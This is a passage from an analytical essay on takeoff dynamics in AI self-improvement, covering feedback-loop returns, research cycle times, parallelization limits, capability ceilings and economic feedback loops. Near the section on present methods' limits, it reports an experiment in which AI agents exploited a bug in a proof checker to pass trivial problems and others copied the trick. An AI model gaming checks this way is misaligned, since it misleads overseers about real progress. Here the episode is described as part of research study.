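Here e is the percentage rise in the time horizon from a 1% rise in training compute. The 1 in the brackets represents the direct effect of larger training runs, and r represents the effect of more experiments on algorithms. With the paper's e of about 0.45 and an r of 0.95, a 1% rise in compute raises the time horizon by about 0.9%. Halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon, so a doubling time of seven months becomes fourteen months.

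To check that e is constant, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, because the models in each family used much the same algorithms. After accounting for differences between families and benchmarks, a single slope explained 91% of the remaining variation in time horizons, though gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models. Correcting for inefficient ratios of training data to model size raised the share explained to 95%, but two families are a small sample.

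One forecast is based on OpenAI's spending projections from September 2025, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. In this forecast, AI reaches a time horizon of one month at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the earlier trend. It reaches the same horizon at 80% reliability seven years later than on that trend. Delays are longer for harder milestones because more of the progress toward them happens after the slowdown begins.

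Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference. With them included, halving compute growth alone cuts time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The results depend more on whether the levelling-off among large models is real. If it is, the delay in reaching a one-week time horizon at 50% reliability rises from two years to seven.

Recent data fit the model only partly. It starts from a time horizon that doubled every seven months between 2019 and 2025, but since 2023 the horizon has doubled every 131 days. If the growth rates of the time horizon and compute were strictly proportional, the growth rate of compute would also have had to rise by about 60%. OpenAI's projected research and development spending less than doubled between 2024 and 2025, so better training methods or help from AI in research may explain some of the difference. The more AI labour contributes, the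 less a slowdown in compute would delay these milestones.

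## The time each research cycle takes

A laboratory has to wait for results no matter how many chips it has. Researchers, human or artificial, must find an improvement, build it into a new system and train that system before it can help with the next improvement. Ord calls the time for one cycle the generation time, a term he borrows from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. The standard growth equation has no such delay. A rises continuously, and every tiny gain in software quality speeds up research immediately.

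### Infinite growth by a fixed date

If r stays above 1 under full automation on fixed hardware, A becomes infinite at a finite date in the standard equation. Ord gives a general test for when this happens. If dA/dt = f(A), then a small rise dA takes time dA/f(A). The total time for A to rise from today's level to infinity is therefore the integral of 1/f(A) over that range, and A becomes infinite at a finite date only if this integral is finite.

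Growth can be faster than any exponential and still fail the test. Ord's example is dA/dt = A log A, where the growth rate rises with A but the integral is infinite. If A grows from 10 to 100 in one period, it reaches 10,000 after a second period of the same length and 100 million after a third, but it is finite at every date. This could happen if each automated researcher became slightly more productive as their numbers grew, because each learned a little from the others. Ord considers this a narrow case in continuous models, since a little duplication or any increase in the difficulty of finding ideas could eliminate it.

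The case is no longer narrow when research proceeds in steps. Let A_n be software quality after n turns of the loop:

A_(n+1) = A_n + f(A_n)

Suppose each research cycle takes three months and adds A² to A. Starting from 1, A is 2 after three months, then 6, 42 and, at the end of the year, 1,806. The fifth cycle takes it past three million. A never becomes infinite, because only a finite number of cycles fit in before any given date and each adds a finite amount. In the continuous version with the same initial pace, A reaches infinity after three months, when the stepwise version has only doubled.

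A minimum cycle time rules out a mathematical singularity, in which AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time. Cunningham and colleagues define an intelligence explosion this way. Self-sustaining acceleration, which they define separately, could still happen, and so could a takeoff fast enough to produce years of progress in a few months.

A gain of A² is far more explosive than published estimates suggest. The next table uses the parameters from Chan and colleagues' hard takeoff example, with an r of 1.39. Research starts at the same pace in every row, but gains don't accelerate it until the end of a cycle.

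| Cycle length | A after one year | Time to complete ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| None (continuous) | 13 | 18 months |
| 1 month | 8.2 | 22 months |
| 3 months | 5.2 | 30 months |
| 6 months | 3.7 | 42 months |
| 12 months | 2.6 | 5 years |

Three-month cycles delay the ten doublings by a year, but growth still accelerates. Cycle length matters less when returns are low, because the delayed gains would have sped up research less. With an r of 0.8 (λ = 0.8, β = 1), three-month cycles increase the time for ten doublings only from 7.6 years to about 8.3.

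### Cycles that keep getting shorter

The argument against infinite growth fails if the cycles shrink quickly enough. Ord describes a 1985 model by Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, in which AI speeds up the computers it runs on. Each doubling of computer speed makes the AI work twice as fast. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

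Ord proves a theorem that covers all such cases. Let T_n be the length of the nth cycle and ΔA_n the gain it produces. A becomes infinite by a finite date if and only if the cycle times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an infinite one:

ΣT_n < ∞ and ΣΔA_n = ∞

Cycle times of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on meet the first condition because they add up to 2. Cycle times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on do not meet it, because their sum grows without limit even though each cycle is shorter than the last.

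Meeting one condition by a wide margin does not make up for failing the other. In one of Ord's examples, cycle times shrink as 1/n and every cycle multiplies A by 2^A. A grows extraordinarily fast but never becomes infinite. In another, cycle times shrink slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, and the nth cycle adds only 1/n to A. Here A does become infinite, because the gains, though ever smaller, add up without limit.

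Real cycles almost certainly cannot shrink towards zero. Forethought has raised the possibility that AI systems could keep shortening the time needed to train their successors, but Ord expects this time to reach a minimum. If each cycle kept raising A by the same percentage, growth would accelerate while the cycles were getting shorter, then settle into a fast exponential once their length stopped falling.

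For example, suppose cycles start at three months, each is 10% shorter than the last until they reach one week, and each raises A by 10%. After about 28 months, A is 11 times its starting value and the cycles stop shrinking. A then grows at a steady 142-fold a year, compared with less than 1.5-fold a year if the cycles had stayed at three months.

Ord warns against using the doubling time of A instead of the generation time. In the example with a gain of A² every three months, A takes three months to double at first but doubles about every 17 days on average during the fourth cycle. The doubling time approaches zero even though each cycle still takes three months. A rising growth rate is therefore weak evidence that A will become infinite. If A grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the third and so on, it would be about 310 times its starting value after a year but would never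 become infinite. Ord suggests requiring frontier laboratories to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning.

### How many researchers can work at once

The standard equation also implies that a laboratory with enough labour can progress at any speed. With λ at 0.8, a millionfold increase in research effort makes progress about 63,000 times as fast, so a doubling of software quality that now takes 4.5 months would take about three minutes. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that such models break down when labour is extremely abundant, because researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and hardware speed is limited. The historical data behind the models cover growth of only a few percent a year.

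*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell 2026) gives the example of raising productivity at a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could double it in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds. Trammell concludes that today's tools limit how much research effort anyone can use productively at once. He calls the means of dividing, coordinating and combining research "parallelization technology". Software that coordinates teams of AI agents is one example.

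Useful research effort is then the smaller of two quantities, the available effort E and the amount P that existing parallelization technology can put to use. The standard equation becomes:

growth rate of A = δ × min(E, P)^λ / A^β

Once E exceeds P, more labour has no effect, so even unlimited labour gives a finite speed. If P is fixed at 1,000 times today's research effort, with λ at 0.8 and β at 1, unlimited AI labour initially makes progress 251 times as fast. The first ten doublings of A take about 18 months instead of 384 years, but the next ten take more than 1,500 years, because ideas keep getting harder to find while useful effort stays fixed. Up to the tenth doubling, this looks much like the hard takeoff with an r of 1.39, although growth slows throughout.

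Better technology would raise P, and the outcome depends on how quickly. If P keeps up with the supply of research labour, the standard result holds. If P lags somewhat, Trammell finds that an explosion still occurs, but more slowly. If P rises just fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely. In the equation above, with r at 1.39, P has to rise by about 65% with every doubling of A to keep growth steady.

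*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) credits Trammell with a softer limit. Researchers would first divide up the tasks that are easiest to do in parallel, so each further increase in their number would help less. The growth rate of A is then proportional to the logarithm of the number of researchers, so every tenfold increase in researchers adds the same amount to it. If the number of AI researchers grows in proportion to A, the result is essentially Ord's A log A, in which growth accelerates but never becomes infinite. This assumes that ideas do not get harder to find. If they do, with any β above zero, the growth rate eventually falls, because A^β outgrows log A.

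Trammell gives two reasons why AI research would run into such limits. The first is that training runs and experiments contain computations that have to wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more experiments to run in parallel, but finishing each one sooner takes better technology, such as faster chips. The second is that researchers have to coordinate their work.

AI researchers may coordinate much more easily than people do. New copies can start with the same knowledge, without years of training, and can share code and experiment logs, so Trammell expects automation could cause a large one-time jump in P. But copies of one model tend to have the same biases, and he suspects that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. He also points out that AI could speed up research by becoming more intelligent, not only more numerous.

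No one has measured how fast P can grow. Past progress provides little evidence about it because, in Trammell's view, the main constraint has usually been a shortage of researchers rather than of ways to use them. He proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, for a fixed time. This would show how many agents can work on the problem before adding more stops helping, and how much that number rises with better coordination tools. He still thinks automating research would probably produce a technological explosion, but he regards forecasts of its timing as incomplete without this measurement.

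### Training runs, updates and hardware

The feedback loops in AI differ enormously in length. Ord's examples range from seconds to decades.

| What AI improves | Approximate time for one cycle |
|---|---|
| The scaffold, the software through which a model uses tools | Seconds |
| Pretraining of a new model | Months; frontier training runs can take three months or more |
| Chip supply and data centres | Years of manufacturing and construction |
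| A successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest patterns on chips | Decades |

The figures for training runs and manufacturing come from Chan and colleagues. AI already helps design chips, and a new chip design that uses an existing manufacturing process does not have to wait for new lithography. But AI cannot run on the new chips until a factory has made them, so faster design shortens only part of the cycle.

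The same holds for training. Suppose a new model takes six months, with three spent finding and testing improvements and three on the final run. AI that did the first part instantly would only double the number of models a laboratory could develop one after another. This follows from Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the part of a job that cannot go faster limits the speed-up of the whole. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the law to scientific research. If 10% of the work consists of insights that have to come one after another, speeding up the other 90% makes research at most ten times as fast. That would still compress a century of biology into a decade. The limit assumes that the insights come no faster than before. If AI reached them five times as fast, research could be up to 50 times as fast.

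If training becomes more efficient, a laboratory could either shorten the training run or keep it at three months and train a better model. Competition gives it a reason to train the better model, although during a takeoff an earlier successor might be worth more.

Chan and colleagues mention that a laboratory could also avoid long runs by repeatedly improving the same model through post-training. The laboratory keeps the result of the expensive first stage and can use the improved model for research almost immediately. They don't say how long such an update typically takes, and they say it is unclear how much improvement the approach can yield. Ord doubts that the shortest loops can achieve much alone. An agent that keeps redesigning its own scaffold may improve at first, but he thinks it very unlikely to keep accelerating while the underlying model stays the same.

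The earlier table gives a rough idea of how much frequent updates could matter. With an r of 1.39, replacing three-month cycles with monthly ones shortens ten doublings from 30 months to 22, if updates bring as much progress per month as training new models. If they brought only half as much, the ten doublings would take about 40 months. Monthly updates would have to bring roughly 70% as much progress per month to match full retraining every three months.

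A laboratory can update its current model while the next one trains, so frequent updates would probably speed up a takeoff somewhat. But even instant updates would save only a year of the 30 months. Over many doublings, the gains available from one base model might run out, and the laboratory would again have to wait for a new training run. A three-month cycle is a weak reason to expect low returns. A feedback loop that depended on new generations of hardware would be much slower, because each cycle would take years and even high returns could not compress years of progress into months.

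## Ceilings on algorithms and on intelligence

Even a fast feedback loop with high returns ends when little is left to improve. In the logistic equation, a ceiling K multiplies the growth rate of A by (1 − A/K), so growth is only 1% slower when A is at 1% of K, and 10% slower when A is at 10%. The table shows the growth of software that starts at 1 and would double every year without a ceiling.

| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 1 million |
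|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 32 |
| 8 | 256 | 204 | 256 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 1,023 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 | 31,728 |

After five years, the path with a ceiling is only 3% below the path without one, and nobody can measure software quality precisely enough to detect that difference. With a ceiling of 1,000, growth does not slow by a tenth until A reaches 100, and about three years later A is halfway to the ceiling.

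A ceiling is just as hard to detect when growth is accelerating. Ord expects a hyperbola, the curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date, to stop fitting sooner than an exponential would, though not necessarily at a lower level of A. In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a Google DeepMind study of AI progress beyond human level, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues also expect friction to turn such a curve into an S-curve long before it becomes infinite. They say nobody knows when this would happen for automated AI research. They would like to find regularities that predict the plateau from early data, but the early part of a logistic curve contains almost no information about K.

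### Growth spurts

Individual components of AI software can reach a limit long before the software as a whole does. Cunningham and colleagues give two reasons why this would make an acceleration temporary.

One is a low ceiling on the part that AI is improving. The code at 50% efficiency, for example, can only become twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell 700-fold over the following seven years. That is more than nine doublings, so perfecting the code would equal about nine months of progress at that rate.

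The other is a component that AI does not improve, like the fixed step in the earlier two-step training process. Overall efficiency there follows

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

where AI improves only A₂. If both start at 2, A is 1, and raising A₂ a hundredfold brings A only to 1.98. For A to keep accelerating at that stage, each 1% rise in A₂ would have to speed up further improvements in A₂ by more than 2%, with no help from better overall efficiency. This requires a β below −1 for that component, so discoveries would have to make later ones far easier. Even then, A could never exceed 2.

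Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results take little compute to check, such as making finished models run faster, and less with new model architectures, which take a lot of compute to test. A sudden acceleration in work that is easy to check would therefore be weak evidence that the acceleration will last.

However, low ceilings on components do not imply a low ceiling on the whole. Genewein and colleagues attribute the past decade's gains in algorithmic efficiency, about threefold a year, largely to many small changes that built on each other. Over ten years, that rate gives a gain of nearly 60,000-fold, or about 16 doublings. Sixteen components with room for one doubling each could have produced all of it if their gains multiplied. The total depends on whether researchers keep finding new components to improve, and they can all move to A₁ as A₂ stops mattering.

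### How far software is from its limits

Physics limits how much computing a given amount of energy and space can support, but we can infer little from this about how much intelligence software could get out of a particular chip. The best-understood theoretical limit is AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent. It considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings, gives simpler ones more weight, updates the weights as observations come in, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No agent can do better on average across all computable environments when simpler environments are given more weight.

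AIXI is incomputable, so it can't show how close a real machine could come to it. Genewein and colleagues note that programs can approximate AIXI and improve with more computing power, but that brute-force versions need very rapidly growing amounts of computing power for linear gains in intelligence. Any practical system has to build in assumptions about the world that shorten the search, and those assumptions can impose their own ceiling.

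The human brain is a more practical reference point because it proves that learning as efficient as a person's is physically possible. It doesn't prove that software on digital chips can match that efficiency, since analogue computation may use less energy. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* also estimates how far efficiency could rise above the brain's level. Davidson and Houlden asked various people what improvements might be possible and how large they would be, then had others review the answers. One reviewer thought further fundamental improvements might exist, and the estimate allows for them to avoid being too low.

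The distance between current algorithms and the limit sets the maximum size of a jump on fixed hardware. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which combines hardware with better algorithms, has grown about tenfold a year. They round this down from 11.25, the product of cheaper computing (a factor of 1.5), higher spending (2.5) and better algorithms (3). A tenfold improvement in software alone therefore equals about one year of recent progress from all three sources.

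Multiplying the growth rate by (1 − A/K) adds a ceiling, K, to the earlier hard-takeoff example, in which r is 1.39. The next table gives the time until A reaches half its ceiling.

| Ceiling, as a multiple of present software quality | Equivalent progress at the recent pace | Time to half the ceiling, immediate feedback | Time to half the ceiling, three-month cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 years | 16 months | 23 months |
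| 100,000 | 5 years | 19 months | 34 months |
| 10 billion | 10 years | 19 months | 42 months |

Loop strength stays close to 1.39 for most of the climb, but falls to 1 when A reaches 28% of its ceiling and to 0.7 at half. With a ceiling of 100, the loop barely outpaces ordinary progress. With a ceiling of 10 billion and three-month cycles, the last nine months bring more than five years' worth of progress. A ceiling less than about 3.6 times the present level would prevent any acceleration, despite the high initial loop strength.

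The height of the ceiling therefore matters as much as r, and it is much harder to estimate. In a comment on their work, one of the two researchers calls the figures for the limits "especially speculative" and accepts the criticism that their simulation used too narrow a range for the distance to the ceiling, and so gave too little weight to really dramatic explosions. But a wider range would also extend downwards, making a brief spurt more likely too.

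### Chalmers's argument

A high ceiling on A does not guarantee a high ceiling on what AI can do, because ability may rise much more slowly than efficiency. Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), deals with this by restating Good's argument in terms of intelligence. He uses "AI" for a machine of human-level intelligence, "AI+" for one above that level and "AI++" for one vastly above it. Leaving aside his qualifications about timing and about events that might intervene, such as a catastrophe or a decision to stop, the argument runs as follows:

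1. There will be AI (the equivalence premise).
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ (the extension premise).
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ (the amplification premise).
4. Therefore, there will be AI++.

The equivalence premise does not require intelligence above human level to be possible, since people already show that human-level intelligence is. The extension premise requires that intelligence at least slightly above human level be possible, and it assumes that people will build AI by a method they can take further, for instance with faster computers or more training.

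A ceiling at human level seems unlikely. Genewein and colleagues list several advantages of digital systems that grow with computing power: the systems can think faster, hold more in memory, copy themselves with everything they have learned, and share new experience directly. None of these advantages requires a fundamentally better algorithm, and together they would probably take a human-level system somewhat past human level.

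The amplification premise has to support a much larger step, and it is where Good's argument is weak. A series of ever better designers reaches AI++ only if the improvements don't shrink too fast. Chalmers's proportionality thesis guarantees that they don't, but he describes three ways the thesis might fail. Intelligence might have an upper limit. Returns might diminish, as in the earlier series where each improvement is half the size of the last. Or intelligence might be a poor guide to the ability to design AI, so a more intelligent machine need not be a better designer.

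The thesis also depends on how intelligence is measured, and no agreed scale makes "10% more intelligent" meaningful. Genewein and colleagues describe two possibilities. If capability rises in proportion to effective compute, tenfold annual growth in compute makes AI ten times as capable each year. If capability rises with the logarithm of compute, the same growth adds a fixed step each year. In the second case, a ceiling of 10 billion on A allows only ten such steps, and we would need to know what each step enables AI to do before calling the result a takeoff. Cunningham and colleagues argue that capability, measured by an index of benchmark results, has so far responded to efficiency at a roughly constant rate. But capability could still have a ceiling farther up, because growth toward a ceiling can look unbounded at first, as it does in the early years of a logistic curve.

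### More speed and more intelligence

Some of the growth in AI ability might be growth in speed alone. In 2012 Marcus Hutter, an AI theorist and co-author of *From AGI to ASI*, distinguished gains in speed from gains in intelligence. He imagined digital minds living in a simulated world that they keep improving. As Genewein and colleagues summarise his account, when these minds approach a singularity, they may notice only that the physical world outside seems to slow down enormously. If the minds and their surroundings all run 1,000 times as fast, they do a thousand years of thinking in one outside year, but they still live ordinary lives and find problems as hard as before.

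Speed without greater intelligence is still enough for a hard takeoff, because a takeoff is hard if it happens quickly by the outside world's clock. A laboratory whose human-level researchers think 1,000 times as fast could do centuries of theoretical work in months. But any wait would also feel 1,000 times as long to them, so a three-month training run would feel like 250 years. Speed alone therefore helps least with work that depends on experiments, unless the researchers use the time to find ways of doing without them.

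Many systems working together could also make up for a limit on individual intelligence. Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence as a system that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks, and they argue that millions of human-level systems might meet this definition even if no single system ever became a genius. They leave open which problems such groups could solve. A large group can divide up a search through candidate drugs, but adding members may not help with an insight that one mind must reach alone. On fixed hardware, the number of copies also depends on A, so a low ceiling on efficiency would limit the size of the group.

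### Hard problems and chaotic systems

Some problems get harder so quickly as they grow that even a large increase in intelligence helps little. Suppose each additional item doubles the work of solving a scheduling problem exactly. A computer 1,000 times as fast can then handle only ten more items in the same time, and one 10 billion times as fast can handle 33 more. If AI research consisted of problems like this, even enormous growth in A would produce little further growth, much as in Yudkowsky's fizzle.

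Genewein and colleagues accept that such limits hold for superintelligent systems but doubt that they matter much in practice. They give the example of chess, where perfect play would require an impossibly large search, but programs play extremely well with a tiny fraction of it. Hardness results usually concern exact solutions in the worst case, while a new training algorithm only has to improve on the previous one.

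To show that superintelligence would be of little use for some task, one would need to prove that even good approximate solutions are infeasible. Theoretical results are much less helpful for approximate solutions than for exact ones, and Genewein and colleagues argue that there may be no general shortcut for finding out how good an approximation can get. In data compression, for example, theory defines the shortest program that reproduces a file exactly, but there is no way to predict how good the shorter, inexact versions will be without running them. Computational hardness is therefore poor evidence of either a low or a high ceiling.

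Chaos also limits prediction, because small measurement errors grow exponentially. If errors in measuring today's weather double every two days, measurements 1,000 times as precise extend a forecast by only about 20 days. Genewein and colleagues also suggest that computers may be unable to simulate living organisms, economies and societies precisely enough, in which case even a superintelligent system would have to experiment at the pace of the real world. These limits restrict what such a system could achieve in medicine or politics more than they restrict the feedback loop, since AI research doesn't need long-range forecasts of organisms, economies or societies. Controlling a system can also be easier than predicting it. For example, a pilot flies through turbulence by continually correcting the plane's course, without forecasting every gust.

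### Limits of present methods

A ceiling near human level might come from the way developers build AI rather than from the nature of intelligence. Alexander Lerchner, who also co-wrote *From AGI to ASI*, has proposed an "abstraction barrier". Today's systems learn mainly from text that already expresses human concepts, and they may be able to recombine these concepts but not form fundamentally new ones. A model trained on as much text as today's models, but all of it written before Newton, would presumably not arrive at general relativity. If new concepts have to come from observation and experiment, the pace of empirical science would limit the growth of intelligence.

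Nobody has run this test, and the hypothesis rests on a contested view that computation cannot create new concepts without a being that has experiences. The barrier, if it exists, may also matter less for AI research than for physics. If most efficiency gains come from small changes, a system that only recombines known ideas could find many of them. The barrier would matter more once those ran out and further progress required a new kind of learning system.

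Data could impose a limit sooner. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that developers will run out of high-quality human text later this decade. Models that repeatedly train on their own unfiltered output can stop improving or get worse. AlphaZero avoided this problem in board games by using search to find better moves than its network would have chosen alone, then training the network on the results. The method works well in games because the rules determine who has won, but in most fields it is much harder to check whether one answer is better than another.

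Evaluation faces the same difficulty. Once AI surpasses people, human answers can no longer serve as the standard for judging it, and AI research may stall if there is no other way to distinguish better systems from worse ones. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI agents had to prove increasingly difficult mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automated proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. Other agents copied the trick, while some objected and organised a boycott. A laboratory that relied on this checker would have recorded rapid progress after real progress had stopped. The objections suggest that AI could help to catch such failures, but the agents had no way to stop the cheating.

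### High ceilings and intermediate plateaus

Believers in a hard takeoff can accept that all growth ends but argue that only a low ceiling would weaken their case. Even *Against the singularity hypothesis*, a critique by the philosopher David Thorstad, takes the hypothesis to require accelerated growth that leads to a discontinuity in human history. Growth could do that without continuing forever. If software could improve 10 billion-fold before levelling off, the eventual limit would not reassure people living through the improvement.

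This reply is correct about the final ceiling. The physical and mathematical limits seem to lie far above human ability, and there is no good argument that they lie just above it. Anyone who expects bounded returns to prevent a hard takeoff therefore needs to identify an obstacle that AI would reach well before those limits.

Temporary plateaus are the best candidate for a limit that would slow takeoff. Suppose present methods allow a hundredfold improvement and a different approach would later allow another thousandfold. The total is 100,000-fold, as in the second row of the earlier table, but progress slows near 100-fold until someone finds the new approach. If that takes five years, the whole climb lasts more than six years instead of 19 months, even with immediate feedback. Genewein and colleagues think the present approach could reach its limits by the end of the decade, and that the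 timing of a replacement is nearly impossible to predict.

AI might shorten the wait. A laboratory at the first plateau would have up to 100 times as much AI labour as before on the same chips, and the slowdown would give it a strong reason to use that labour to look for something new. Success would depend on whether AI has the abilities that the abstraction barrier puts in doubt, and on whether the laboratory has enough spare compute to test unfamiliar ideas at a useful scale.

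## From gains in AI research to wider capability and revenue

Even if software quality kept accelerating, most of the gains could stay within AI research. The feedback loop requires AI to get better at improving algorithms, but not at treating patients, running factories or settling insurance claims.

### Narrow and broad capability

Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capability, which helps AI find better algorithms, from broad capability, which raises output in the rest of the economy. Only narrow capability feeds back into A, so broad capability can lag far behind without weakening the software loop.

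How far it lags depends on the pass-through, the percentage by which broad capability rises when A rises by 1%:

growth of broad capability = pass-through × growth of A

If the pass-through is constant, broad capability accelerates whenever A does. If it falls, broad capability accelerates only when A's growth rate rises faster than the pass-through falls. In the earlier hard-takeoff example, with an r of 1.39, each doubling of A raises its growth rate by 31%, enough to offset a fall in the pass-through of up to 24% per doubling. The table shows the result of ten doublings of A when the pass-through starts at 1.

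| Pass-through, with each doubling of A | Growth rate of A at the end, compared with the start | Growth rate of broad capability at the end, compared with the start | Total rise in broad capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 15 times | 15 times | 1,024-fold |
| Falls by 20% | 15 times | 1.6 times | 16-fold |
| Falls by 30% | 15 times | 0.4 times | 6.6-fold |

In the bottom row, only narrow capability accelerates. The ten doublings take about 18 months, and broad capability would have risen 11-fold in that time if it had kept growing at its initial rate. Further doublings of A would hardly help, because broad capability can rise no more than sevenfold in total.

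Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a shortage of data could reduce the pass-through. Computers already outperform people on many well-defined optimization problems, so larger training runs might be enough for AI to surpass people at improving algorithms, but not at practical work for which there is little data. Benchmark results have so far responded steadily to gains in efficiency, which suggests a constant pass-through. But benchmarks favour questions whose answers are easy to score, so results could keep rising while broad capability fell behind.

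### Work that is easy to check

The dividing line is probably not exactly between AI research and all other fields. Chan and colleagues explain that in programming and mathematics, a model can learn from its own successful attempts because a computer can check the results. AI research shares some of this advantage, since an agent can change a training program, run it and see whether the model learns faster. Progress in biology might depend more on feedback from the physical world, which is slower, noisier and more expensive.

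Suppose a program takes ten minutes to test and an experiment on cells takes two weeks. An AI system could then go through about 2,000 rounds of programming, each building on the last, before it learned the result of one cell experiment. Running many cell experiments at once would provide more data, but the system would still have to wait two weeks before it could use the results to design the next experiment. If random variation between experiments doubled, the system would also need four times as many to measure an effect with the same precision.

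A narrow acceleration might therefore cover much of mathematics and software as well as AI research. Cunningham and colleagues expect the results to be "exceptionally jagged", with solutions to old mathematical puzzles and perhaps new materials from computational chemistry, but slow progress in messier fields.

Narrow progress could also lead to broad progress. They mention that a system built to do well on benchmarks might discover an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples and keeps learning after its release. Such an algorithm would help most where data are scarce, which is where the pass-through would otherwise fall. However, discovering it might require research that is hard to check. An agent can test within hours whether a change makes a small model train faster, but testing whether a model learns well on the job may take months of use in many workplaces.

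### Two weak loops that accelerate together

Broad capability also matters to AI research because it brings in revenue to pay for chips and data. Those chips and data can lift growth over the threshold when the software loop alone is too weak.

The table describes a hypothetical laboratory that improves its software and buys chips. It shows how much a 1% improvement in the software, or a 1% increase in the number of chips, changes the laboratory's yearly software progress and chip purchases.

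| | 1% better software | 1% more chips | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software progress per year | +0.7% | +0.4% | +1.1% |
| New chips per year | +0.5% | +0.6% | +1.1% |

Better software makes the laboratory's products more valuable, which lets it add more chips. More chips let it run more experiments and serve more customers. To keep a steady percentage growth rate, yearly additions must rise by 1% whenever the total rises by 1%. A 1% rise in software alone raises yearly additions to software by only 0.7%, and a 1% rise in chips alone raises yearly additions to chips by only 0.6%. When both rise by 1%, yearly additions to each rise by 1.1%, so growth accelerates.

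If the first doubling takes a year in each case, software takes about 30 years to double ten times on fixed hardware, and chips take 47 years to double ten times with fixed software. When software and chips grow together, both double ten times in 7.5 years.

Davidson and colleagues derived a condition for any number of such loops. As Cunningham and colleagues present it, the effects form a matrix, like the four central numbers in the table, and growth accelerates if the matrix's largest eigenvalue is above 1. For the table's numbers, this eigenvalue is 1.1, so a balanced set of gains leads to gains 1.1 times as large on the next turn. If the effects of software on chips and of chips on software were half as strong, the eigenvalue would be 0.88 and growth would slow.

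How much gains in capability increase chip purchases is thus as important as the strength of either loop. This depends on how much of AI's value developers can capture. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that chatbots are worth substantially more to their users than developers earn from them. Competition could widen that gap by lowering prices, which would leave developers less to spend on hardware for a given gain in capability.

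AI company revenue has been growing roughly threefold a year, but outside investment still pays for most of the companies' spending. For now, the feedback loop from AI progress to further investment depends largely on investors' expectations. Investors can fund chips years before customer revenue could, but they can also stop after a disappointing year, even if capability is still improving. The loop may also be stronger for one company than for the whole industry, since a single developer can buy more chips without raising chip prices much.

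### The condition for the whole economy

In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues apply the condition to a whole economy, where AI workers produce goods and services as well as research. Growth becomes explosive if each dollar spent on running AI eventually returns more than a dollar of output. This depends on the share of income that now goes to human workers, how quickly returns diminish in AI software and computer hardware, and the share of tasks that AI takes over in each sector.

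If AI automates the same share of tasks in every sector, 13% is enough to reach the threshold. At 8%, the economy's long-run growth rate is only twice what it would otherwise be, so most of the effect comes just before the threshold, as with the multiplier from outside inputs. Automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much as automating one in final goods production, because returns to research have diminished much more slowly in hardware than elsewhere.

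The 13% figure is surprisingly low, and Davidson and colleagues say it relies on important simplifications. They assume an elasticity of substitution of 1 between tasks, which leaves out weak links. With weak links, growth would trail off unless AI kept taking over new tasks quickly enough. Past automation also gives some reason for caution, because machines have taken over far more than 13% of the work people did a century ago, but people moved to new kinds of work and growth did not explode. The figure is more useful as evidence that automation in several sectors can add up than as a forecast of when growth will take off.

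Crossing the threshold does not imply a sudden change either. Davidson and colleagues note that an economy only slightly above it may take many decades to reach the point where their equations give infinite output. In the two-loop example, which is 10% above the threshold, each doubling takes only 7% less time than the one before.

### A slow takeoff through factories and power stations

If the software loop is too weak to sustain acceleration on its own but the combined loops are strong enough, takeoff would be slow. AI companies would earn more each year and spend much of the money on chips, data centres and electricity. Better software would make each new data centre more valuable, but the next round of growth would have to wait for new data centres to be built.

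Suppose it takes two years to turn extra revenue into working chips. A software improvement can then speed up research within a month, but the hardware it pays for will not contribute for two years. The economic loop is therefore too slow for a hard takeoff, but it could easily double the rate of progress over several years. Growth might also continue for much longer than a software acceleration on fixed hardware, because chips keep arriving as improvements to algorithms get harder to find.

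A takeoff that depends on building chip factories and power stations would be easier to see coming than one driven by software. Those facilities need land, permits and suppliers, while software progress can take place almost entirely inside a laboratory. Limits on chips, power and capital could still stop the acceleration.

### The case for broad automation

When revenue and hardware determine how fast AI advances, the range of work that AI can do may matter more than its skill at AI research. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued this in an Epoch AI essay, *Most AI Value Will Come from Broad Automation, Not from R&D* (2025). They contend that research spending accounts for only a modest part of past productivity growth, and that much of the rest came from investment in equipment and from sources such as better management and learning by doing. They also doubt that AI could fully replace researchers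 long before it replaced other workers. Research involves handling unfamiliar tools, working with colleagues and completing long projects, and an AI system that could do all of this could do many other jobs.

Standard growth models support part of the argument. In an ordinary economy, adding machines without adding workers eventually leaves machines idle. *Eureka all day long* reports the view of Anson Ho of Epoch AI that, once machines can replace people, an economy can use all the capital it can get, and that adding AI is much faster than waiting for the population to grow.

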